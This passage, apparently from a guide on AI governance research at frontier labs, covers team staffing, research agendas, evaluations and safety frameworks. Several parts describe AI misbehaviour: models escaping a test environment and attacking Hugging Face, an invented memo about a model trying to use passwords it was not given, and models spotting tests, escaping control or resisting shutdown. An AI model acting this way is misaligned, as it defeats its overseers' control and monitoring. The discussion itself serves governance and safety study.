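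A strict requirement shuts out most experts on governments, courts and economies. It also tends to produce a team with similar training and blind spots. Ball's approach avoids these problems, and he planned for his team to work closely with OpenAI's technical staff, who could supply the technical expertise it lacked.

The best argument for requiring more comes from the DeepMind safety leader's wish, in reply to vishal's notice, to design governance mechanisms together with alignment mechanisms, which are techniques for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Suppose a governance researcher proposes that companies must monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. This rule is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and some training methods could make that reasoning less reliable. If the governance and alignment groups work separately,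 the company could adopt the rule and later train the model in a way that makes the monitoring ineffective.

That argument requires somebody on the team, but not everybody, to understand training methods in detail. A team that advises on rules would probably need only one or two people with practical experience, provided their colleagues can follow a technical paper. A team that takes its own measurements needs to be mostly engineers.

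### An illustrative example: staffing a team of six

The following team is invented, though its projects resemble questions on the companies' agendas. A founder has six posts and three projects:

- a rule for when the company should warn governments that AI is speeding up its own research;
- a study of whether companies that adopt AI hire fewer junior staff;
- a proposal on who is responsible for an AI agent that runs without human oversight.

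The founder first plans to hire a political scientist, an economist, a lawyer, a machine learning engineer, a forecaster and a former official. To test this plan, the founder breaks the projects into tasks and marks who could lead each task and who else knows enough to check the result.

| Task | Political scientist | Economist | Lawyer | Engineer | Forecaster | Former official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
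| Warning rule: measure the speed of AI research | | | | leads | checks | |
| Warning rule: choose the level that triggers a warning | | | | checks | leads | |
| Warning rule: predict how governments would react | leads | | | | | checks |
| Hiring study: interview employers | checks | leads | | | | |
| Hiring study: separate AI's effect from other causes | | leads | | | checks | |
| Agent proposal: apply existing liability law | | | leads | | | checks |
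| Agent proposal: build an identifier for agents | | | | leads | | |
| Agent proposal: try to forge the identifier | | | | | | |

The team has nobody with security skills, so the last row is empty and nobody can check the work in the row above it. The engineer could try to forge the identifier, but people are bad at attacking things they have just built. If nobody does this task, the team might propose a law that depends on an identifier any competent criminal could fake.

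The founder can hire a seventh person, borrow someone from elsewhere in the company, or commission an outsider. At the bottom of Anthropic's advertised ranges, the six salaries come to roughly $1.9 million a year before equity and benefits. (This assumes the analyst's minimum for the official, the rule of law minimum for the lawyer and the political scientist, and the Takeoff Intel minimum for the engineer and the forecaster.) A seventh would add at least $295,000, for a task that might take six weeks. An outsider would cost less but would need access to an unreleased model, and arranging that could take longer than the work. The founder should borrow a security engineer and agree the dates in writing with that engineer's manager before the project begins. If later projects keep needing the same skill, the founder should then hire someone who has it.

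The economist has too much work, because interviewing dozens of employers takes months and the statistical analysis has to be done as well. An outsider is the better choice for the interviews, because they need no confidential data and employers may speak more freely to a university than to a company that sells them AI. Anthropic has given outside economists grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for projects lasting up to six months, and the largest grant would cost under 3% of the team's salaries. Anthropic also runs a four-month fellowship for people who want to work on the institute's questions with a mentor from its staff.

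Commissioning research also takes staff time, because somebody has to write the brief, choose the researcher and judge the result. OpenAI's *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships* advertises a job managing relationships with independent experts, which suggests that commissioning becomes a lot of work when a company does it often. In the example, the former official has no task to lead and so could do this work.

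The grid also shows that the engineer leads a task on two projects at once, so the founder could wait to start the agent proposal until the measurements for the warning rule are running. The team has no historian or philosopher. These three projects can probably do without one, but a team would need one to work out what a good society with AGI would look like.

### Testing candidates

The usual first test is a writing sample. Anthropic asks economists for a job-market paper (the main piece of research that new economics PhDs show to employers) or a similar article. OpenAI asked its geopolitics applicants for existing work on their subject and told them not to write anything new. Using existing work spares applicants unpaid labour. Finished work shows what someone can do with enough time, but it is weaker evidence of what they can do on a short deadline. A polished paper may also owe a lot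 to a supervisor, co-author, editor or language model. Anthropic has all applicants confirm that they understand its guidelines on using AI in their applications.

A work trial gets closer to the job. The company pays a candidate to do a short, realistic task, and ideally two people mark the result without knowing who wrote it. None of the companies mentions a work trial in the seven adverts, though they may use them later in the process. A company could, for example, give a candidate both sets of results from Favaro and Clark's test of research judgement and three hours to write a page for the chief executive on what they imply about self-improvement. A good candidate would explain why the two figures differ, say how confident they are, and make a recommendation. Longer trials give better evidence but are hard for people with jobs or young children, so half a day is a sensible limit.

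If the role involves briefing executives, the founder should also have an interviewer challenge the candidate's memo in conversation. A candidate who abandons a correct conclusion at the first sign of displeasure, or defends a wrong one to the end, will be little help in a dispute over a release.

### Common hiring errors

One mistake is to expect one person to have all the expertise the work needs. Anthropic wants its rule of law researcher to have deep expertise in AI and also in law, government, political science or public policy. Few people have both, and a company that insists on it may leave the post empty for a year when a lawyer and an engineer working together could have started in a month. Both DeepMind and Anthropic encourage people who do not meet every criterion to apply, but this helps only if the recruiters who screen applications are also told not to require every criterion.

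Recruiting through one network is an efficient way to find people who already know the subject, but it also tends to bring in people who share the founder's assumptions. DeepMind's first notice appeared on a forum for effective altruists, a community with a long-standing interest in risks from AI, and Ball asked the readers of his own newsletter to contact him. Advertising in a public administration journal, or through a trade union's research department, would bring in fewer qualified applicants but more varied ones.

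Companies can also select for agreement without intending to. Anthropic tells applicants that it highly values their answer to "Why do you want to work at Anthropic?" For its transformative AI post, it wants economists who treat its scenarios as "live questions worth modeling rigorously". Some of this is reasonable, since an economist who thinks the whole subject is nonsense would model it poorly. But sceptics are the most likely to notice when people have stopped questioning a forecast. An interviewer could ask every candidate what evidence would lead them to advise delaying a product and what evidence would convince them that the company's fears were exaggerated, since someone who can answer only one of these questions has probably already decided.

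Finally, a company may hire a scholar who expects to publish for a job that consists mostly of memos, and the scholar leaves after a first year spent on confidential briefings. Anthropic tries to prevent this in its advert for research scientists on Takeoff Intel, where it warns that the work leads to internal assessments and sections of safety documents "more often than papers", so that applicants who don't want such work can look elsewhere.

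## Choosing questions and working out recommendations

A governance research team can always list more questions than it has people to answer. Anthropic published the list for its institute in May 2026. Anthropic drew it up with staff from across the company and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose job is to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. It expects to revise the questions as evidence comes in. The list has four areas:

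- Economic diffusion covers who adopts AI and what it does to jobs and growth. One question is where a profession will find its senior people if AI takes over the junior work, such as a paralegal's, that used to train them.
- Threats and resilience covers dangerous uses of capable systems. Anthropic asks, for example, whether markets could put a price on AI risks before the harm arrives.
- AI systems in the wild covers the effects of AI on the people and institutions that use it, including what happens to a population's beliefs when much of it consults the same few models.
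- AI-driven R&D covers AI's part in research, above all in research on AI itself. Anthropic also wants to know which sciences will speed up most, and so which human problems scientists will solve first.

### How the questions have changed since 2018

Allan Dafoe wrote an earlier agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), at Oxford before he led DeepMind's team. It sorted the field into three clusters and compared the task to building a city. The technical landscape covers what AI can do and when, like the price and strength of steel in construction. AI politics covers conflicts among companies, publics and states, like those among a city's developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance is the master plan that all the parties might accept. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) posted, Dafoe added a fourth cluster on turning long-term goals into near-term policies.

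Dafoe focused the agenda on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritized them. He named four: totalitarian governments that AI makes almost impossible to remove, war between great powers, superhuman AI with the wrong values, and competition that gradually forces everyone to give up what they care about. Anthropic's list starts with jobs and companies. It includes a few questions about conflict and crisis hotlines but little else on international security, which Dafoe thought might matter most. It also has very little on ideal governance, which he called the least developed cluster.

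Much of the difference comes from eight years of progress, since in 2018 researchers couldn't study how paralegals use chatbots. It also reflects what a company is well placed to find out. Dafoe asked how dangerous a race to build advanced AI would be and how the racers could end it. Anthropic, which is in that race, asks how to slow down an intelligence explosion but not whether competition between companies makes one more dangerous. Neither reason explains that omission as well. Outsiders may be better placed to study the question, and they shouldn't wait for a company to suggest it.

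### Three tests for a question

Dafoe told researchers to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their own skills and interests. His simplest advice was to begin with the question that interests them most. That works well for a tenured scholar, but someone at an AI company also needs to know who will use the answer to make a decision, when they will make it, and whether the answer depends on information that only the company holds.

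The question about shared beliefs does well on all three tests. Anthropic decides how Claude handles disputed subjects, it can change this with each new model, and nobody else can see what Claude's users ask.

The question about junior work gives a more mixed result. Law firms and universities will make most of the decisions, and firms set their trainee numbers every year. Anthropic's data could show which junior tasks people hand to Claude, but not whether lawyers who never did those tasks turn out worse. The institute could publish the list of tasks and leave the question about lawyers' ability to someone who can follow their careers for ten years.

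Anthropic also asks what people can learn from populations for whom paid work was scarce or optional. Answering this question requires no confidential data. A university historian would probably answer it better than the company's own researchers, so the company should pay one to do it.

The tests favour questions whose answers somebody is already waiting for. Few of Dafoe's questions would have passed in 2018, because hardly any official was about to make a decision on superhuman AI. A team could reserve perhaps a fifth of its time for questions that have no decision-maker yet. It should also check existing research. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, sorts this research into problems, options and proposals, which helps a researcher avoid writing a proposal for a problem that nobody has properly described.

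### Measurement and forecasting

To measure how people use AI, a researcher first chooses what to count, and this choice can determine the result. Favaro and Clark's count of merged code, for example, almost certainly exaggerated the gain in productivity. The researcher then takes a sample of conversations and has a model sort them by task, because there are too many for staff to read and reading them would invade users' privacy. People can check the model's sorting on conversations that users have agreed to share. The company then publishes totals only for groups large enough to hide any individual.

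The Anthropic Economic Index is an ongoing study of how people use Claude and what this may mean for work. In its agenda, Anthropic promised to publish more detailed data more often and to add a monthly survey on how people see AI affecting their jobs. A survey can show things that usage logs don't record, such as whether a user's employer has stopped hiring.

The last step is to say whom the data leave out. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-protecting tool for analysing conversations, covered people using the company's app but not businesses that had built Claude into their own software. A business that had automated its whole invoicing department this way would have been missing from the results, although labour economists want to find exactly that kind of user.

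Forecasting starts from a measured trend. The researcher asks what could break it, writes a few distinct scenarios for what might follow, and attaches to each an early sign of it and a decision. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic combined public benchmarks with its own unpublished data and set out scenarios for self-improvement. It concluded that full self-improvement was not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions were ready.

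Readers can criticize such a forecast for overstating or understating the risks. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations praised Anthropic for giving a warning but said it had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. Anthropic planned to bring together policymakers, researchers and civil society to work through the questions, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. That is a sensible next step, since the people who choose a company's scenarios also decide which possibilities to leave out.

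Expert opinion is a weaker basis for a forecast. Dafoe cited a survey in which the typical AI researcher gave about a 10% chance that AI would beat humans at every task within ten years. He added that these researchers had no known record of accurate forecasting. A company's staff may know more about its next model, but they also need a record of accurate forecasting.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers facing a crisis. RAND, an American policy research institute, runs a series called Day After AGI, in which players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a cabinet-level group that advises the president. After a facilitator presents the crisis, the players work out what it means for national security, debate the options and recommend a response. Girven, one of the organisers, reports 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios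 and says the exercises are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict events.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of one scenario with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Repeating the crisis let the researchers see which questions the participants' advice depended on, such as whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only multiplied it, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the particular groups that might misuse them. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

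The organisers wrote such a virus into the scenario, so none of this is evidence of how likely one is. But a governance researcher can use it to decide which disagreements to study next.

In the Two Moonshots scenario from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, the players first learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American AI company then asks for direct government support, saying it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI. The players have to decide how much to believe. A governance team inside such a company could rehearse the company's side of that meeting and find out what evidence it could bring.

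*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after a catastrophe. Rehearsing only the backlash may make a company better at explaining a disaster without helping it prevent one. The "fire drill" in Anthropic's agenda would instead rehearse the response to an intelligence explosion itself.

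### Historical analogy and institutional design

Researchers can use historical analogies to find arrangements that already work elsewhere. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, offers one answer to Anthropic's question about pricing risk. For years the US government has required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require similar estimates for the most severe AI risks.

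The researcher then lists the features that make the old arrangement work and checks whether AI shares them. A bomb damages one place, and an insurer can look up which of its policies cover the surrounding streets. An AI-assisted cyberattack could hit thousands of policyholders in different countries at once, and the insurer may not know which of them run the same software. The analogy is weaker there, but the exercise could still be worthwhile, because insurers who couldn't produce an estimate would have found a gap in what they know about their customers.

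Researchers who design institutions start from a failure and work out who should be able to do what about it. Strauss and colleagues started from the fact that almost nobody outside AI companies can see how the companies' products behave in use. They proposed several levels of access to the companies' logs. Verified academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers who took part in good faith would get some protection from lawsuits. The model for this is the suspicious activity report, which American banks must file when they detect a possible crime and which gives them legal protection if they file it honestly.

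A designer should then read the proposal the way someone trying to get around it would. If logs can reveal harm, a company might keep fewer of them, so the rule would also need to specify which records a company must keep and for how long.

A recommendation should not depend on a forecast that its readers dispute. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a January meeting where experts and policymakers, including two members of Congress, discussed how the US government could prepare for misuse, proliferation and loss of control. They accepted that the timing of AGI was uncertain and the concept contested, but broadly agreed that AI could pose serious risks, which would grow as systems gained abilities rather than beginning at a single milestone. A researcher could therefore recommend what officials should do when a test finds a particular ability, and officials could adopt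 the plan without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

### A proposal in full: international institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied institutional design internationally. Three of its eleven authors, including Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind, and another, Miles Brundage, was at OpenAI. The paper started from the limits of national rules. A model that one country regulates badly can harm people in another, and a government that fears falling behind has a reason to regulate lightly. Many countries may also miss the benefits of AI because they lack computing power, training or a product in their own language.

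From these problems they derived eight functions that somebody might need to perform internationally, and grouped them into four possible institutions.

| Institution | Functions | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN climate panel (IPCC) and similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them, monitor compliance, control inputs such as computing power | The international bodies for civil aviation, atomic energy and money laundering |
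| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI, widen access to it | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the Global Fund, the international nuclear fuel bank |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out or support safety research | The physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER |

The commission's main difficulty is that it would have little science to summarise. A recent climate assessment drew on 14,000 papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse by comparison. Politics could also hinder the commission, because a panel with members from many countries has more legitimacy but may find it harder to agree. Ho and colleagues therefore wanted a clear buffer between the experts and the governments.

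A governance organisation would have to write standards quickly enough to keep up with the technology, but international standards usually take years. It would also need to give countries a reason to join. Countries can refuse flights from places that lack international aviation certification, and they could refuse AI products in the same way. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of data centres. Ho and colleagues thought big projects might be easier to track because advanced AI needs so much computing. Favaro and Clark's comparison with missile silos is less encouraging, and a state that expects its rivals to cheat will want better evidence than either argument provides.

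The collaborative might help less than ordinary development aid, because access to AI alone would do little for a country without reliable electricity or trained staff. It could also spread dangerous abilities if it made powerful general-purpose systems widely available. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or making membership depend on accepting safety rules, but both options would exclude some of the people the project is meant to help.

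The safety project might draw researchers away from the companies where they can do the most good, though joint appointments could help with this. Companies might also refuse to share their models with the project. However, outsiders can run many tests without a copy of the model, and those who need to study its inner workings could often use an older model.

The paper ends without choosing among the four institutions it describes. Ho and colleagues thought a commission worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that it could reach a consensus, and they did not claim that these four institutions were the best way to divide up the work. For an official with a decision to make, the paper is more a list of options than a recommendation. But few officials faced such a decision in 2023, so a list of options may have been the right thing to write.

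The UN now has something close to the commission, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, is one of its two chairs. In July 2026 the panel presented a preliminary report to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with the technology, according to IISD.

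The arrangement includes the kind of buffer Ho and colleagues wanted. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. They supply the evidence, and the UN's 193 member states debate policy in the Dialogue. Fudan University says the Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027. The arrangement can't be credited to the paper, because others had been proposing a panel since at least 2018, and Ho and colleagues cite them.

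The functions of the other institutions have also seen some progress. At the launch of the panel's report, the UN Secretary-General promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI and share in its rewards (United Nations, 2026). Providing this help was part of the collaborative's purpose. On safety research, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives scientists a common agenda, though that is much easier to produce than a shared laboratory. Monitoring is the hardest function to build, and any international agreement to slow AI development would depend on it.

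### From a threat to a decision rule

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) came much closer to recommending a specific action. It proposed a norm that AI companies test each new model for abilities that could cause a catastrophe and use the results to decide whether to train it further or release it. Its 21 authors included Dafoe, Jack Clark of Anthropic and researchers from OpenAI.

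They began with extreme risks, which in their sense could mean tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order. They listed nine abilities that could contribute to such a risk. Some are useful for attack, such as hacking, manipulating people and acquiring weapons. Others would help an AI system escape human control, such as detecting when it is being tested or copying itself to other computers.

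The next step is to turn each ability into a test. For manipulation, Google DeepMind was developing a game called Make-me-say, in which the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Testers should also try to elicit the model's full abilities, as Microsoft's testers now do. The tests should cover a wide range of difficulty, so the company can see a model's results approaching a dangerous level before they reach it.

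In a second set of tests, testers look for signs that the model would use its abilities harmfully, such as resisting shutdown, seeking power or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. These tests are harder to trust, because a model that behaves well in many artificial situations may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to cause harm.

Under the decision rule, a company should treat a model as highly dangerous if it has enough ability to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or its goals are wrong. A good result on the second set of tests therefore doesn't cancel a bad result on the first. To release such a model, the company would need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

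The rule applies at several points. Before a large training run, the company tests smaller models for early signs of trouble, and it delays the run if the results are worrying enough. During training it repeats the tests and can pause. Before release it can withhold the model or restrict who may use it, and after release it keeps testing and can withdraw it. Shevlane and colleagues thought a company might need to test a capable model even before using it internally.

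The recommendation to delay a training run after "sufficiently concerning" results did not define how bad the results had to be, so a manager under pressure to meet a deadline could argue about that phrase for weeks. Companies later set more specific thresholds in their safety frameworks.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Testers can miss an ability. For example, GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its results. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. A company could also train its models to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests.

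Research has since moved closer to real conditions. Shevlane and colleagues listed AI development as one of the nine dangerous abilities, and three years later Favaro and Clark studied it through decisions from actual research sessions at Anthropic. Researchers also put more weight on what happens after release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that an early assessment becomes incomplete when a system gains new tools or responsibilities. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has separate sections on assessing downstream impact and on the risk of losing control.

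It also has a section on secure infrastructure for evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly run test of whether a model could spread itself might end with the model spreading. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, so a company that adopts the norm today needs a rule for testing models as well as for releasing them.

### What company research leaves out

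While an agenda shows what a company intends to study, Strauss and colleagues counted what AI companies had published. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight subjects. For most counts, they divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

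The companies' safety research concentrated on making models behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues looked for research on harms after release by searching the full collection for words connected with eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these areas.

The universities reached only 6%, so this is more a weakness of the whole field than of companies alone. The differences between subjects are more informative. Overall, the universities produced a little over twice as many papers as the companies.

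| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on users' behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Companies came close to matching the universities only on accuracy. The market seems to reward research on made-up answers, since it also improves the product. None of the papers on behaviour, from either group, covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, and a company gains little by publishing evidence that its product is addictive.

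Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with human extinction that makes the model itself look like the main source of danger. The counts fit both explanations and can't distinguish between them. They also fit a third explanation. Harms after release are hard to study until many people are using a product, and few people used these products for much of the period.

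The method probably missed some research. A paper on medical advice counted only if its title or abstract used words such as "hospital" or "clinician". The researchers also left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests. They could count only published work, so the figures don't distinguish subjects a company ignored from subjects it studied without publishing the results. All four researchers belong to the AI Disclosures Project, so their recommendation of more disclosure is unsurprising, but their counts don't depend on it.

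The collection ends in March 2025, and at least Anthropic has done more since. The institute has a research area for AI in everyday use, and the company has interviewed business customers about hiring. Anthropic has also published a review of the evidence on retraining workers and a study of how common tendencies in current models can cause unexpected failures when several AI agents work together. Its agenda includes questions about whether people who rely on AI lose the habit of critical thinking, and how to detect changes in behaviour like those that social media caused.

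Most of this work concerns jobs and broad social change. The agenda has no question about wrong medical advice, bad financial advice or copyright, where a company's own findings could be used against it in court. An outside researcher with access to the data would risk less by studying them. Anthropic asks which transparency rules and tools would let people outside AI companies study real-world use, and it could start to find out by giving a few universities limited samples of its own logs.

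## Turning research into company decisions

Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule companies can use to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, but such a rule can't stop a release until someone with authority adopts it. Governance researchers reach these decision-makers through briefings, memos, draft policies and seats in launch reviews.

A briefing is a conversation, usually with a few pages or slides. It suits an executive who wants to ask questions but leaves little record of what the researcher said. A memo puts the recommendation in writing, so colleagues can check later who knew what. Google DeepMind wants memos that are "easily digestible by internal decision makers". A draft policy can have more influence than either, because staff may apply its wording to every new model for years.

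A seat in a launch review lets a researcher object to a particular release. By the time of the review, the model is finished and the sales staff probably have a date in mind, so a researcher with a serious objection should raise it weeks earlier.

### Who receives the advice

Google has separate bodies for releases and for long-term questions. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, makes recommendations to management and the board about the opportunities and risks of AGI. Its subjects include safety priorities and international standards. The Council only advises, but some of its members can act on its advice in their other roles. A researcher would take a concern about next week's release to the forum and a proposal that Google support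 an international inspection body to the Council.

At Anthropic, most of these decisions fall to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They send the report and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after that.

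The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewers. The Trust normally has no vote on the decision itself. But if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

The Trust's power over the company as a whole is also limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would take control only once enough founders had left. If the founders reject a researcher's advice, the researcher can't count on the Trust to reverse that decision.

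OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power of the three. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to terms with Delaware's attorney general that confirmed the committee could require safeguards or halt a release.

The committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. A governance researcher would have at least one receptive reader on the committee, but the committee can halt a release only if someone warns it in time.

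### An illustrative memo

The following memo, company and figures are invented. Researchers at the company want a new, unreleased model to work on experiments overnight with nobody watching.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to allow unattended runs. The chief scientist decides. |
| Deadline | Thursday at 5 p.m., because the first runs would start on Monday. Without an answer, they do not start. |
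| Options | (a) Allow the runs now. (b) Allow them for four weeks, but block access to the code that trains the next model. (c) Wait six weeks for the full safety assessment. |
| Recommendation | Option (b). |
| Evidence | In 400 supervised runs, the model tried six times to use passwords nobody had given it. Monitoring software caught five of the six attempts. Waiting would delay the research by about a month. |
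| Confidence | High that blocking access protects the next model. Low that the software catches most attempts. |
| What would change the advice | Security staff will stage 50 attempts this week. If the software misses more than five, choose (c). |
| Disagreement | The head of security prefers (c). |

The software caught five out of six attempts, but with so few attempts its true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The author therefore recommends blocking access instead of relying on the software. If it caught 45 of the 50 staged attempts, the range would narrow to roughly 78% to 97%.

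The author also says what happens if the chief scientist doesn't reply. Otherwise the researchers could treat silence as approval and start on Monday. Recording the head of security's view takes one line and lets the chief scientist learn of the disagreement before making the decision.

### How the safety frameworks have changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

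Anthropic originally made the simplest promise, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. It repeated this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). OpenAI rated models in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It promised not to release a model that still rated above "medium" after safeguards, or to keep developing one that still rated "critical". DeepMind promised to test models often enough to notice when one was approaching a "critical capability level", at which it could do severe harm without extra protection.

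Each company has revised its framework since.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits justify the risks | Have safeguards in place before releasing a model with "high" capability, and while developing one with "critical" capability | Review the case for safety before releasing a model that reaches a critical capability level |
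| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Executives, on the advice of a staff Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Loosened | No general promise to stop if safeguards fall short; no fixed list of future safeguards | Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk; OpenAI may relax requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | Some protections may depend on other companies adopting them |
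| Tightened | Outside review of some reports; more powers for the Trust | Separate reports on whether safeguards work | New level for harmful manipulation; reviews also cover some large internal uses |

Words such as "adequate" and "justified" give decision-makers so much discretion that they can, in effect, waive the rule. Changing the text takes more steps at Anthropic, where the chief executive and the officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Trust.

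Anthropic made the largest change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists some of the unconditional commitments, such as keeping at least the current protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic explained that a company that paused alone might lose its ability to do safety research and only let less careful rivals set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

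Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. He also identified flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy. An employee who joined because of the old promise would have a fair complaint. Anthropic itself says that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which supports the critics because it means the company gave up the promise before anything had tested it.

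Still, a promise that a company expects to break gives outsiders false comfort, and Anthropic did at least change the promise publicly. The Trust's new powers and the regular Risk Reports are real gains because they make the company's decisions easier to follow and criticise. But they don't replace the old promise, whose purpose was to stop a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

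Anthropic has now taken one of its thresholds, for AI that automates research, from a draft to a declaration. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions.

To count as dramatic acceleration, progress must meet three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without that help. Finally, it must be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even faster progress.

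Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these increase what Anthropic calls effective scale ninefold. A company moving at double speed would achieve an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a single year.

Anthropic reworded the threshold twice within five months of the February rewrite. Readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) said it meant doubling the progress of AI itself. In July it decided that AI speeding up research would not meet the threshold if other factors slowed research down and left overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

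In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public sentence was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to its own limit.

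In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it estimated the speed-up itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held around fifteen interviews. METR relied partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

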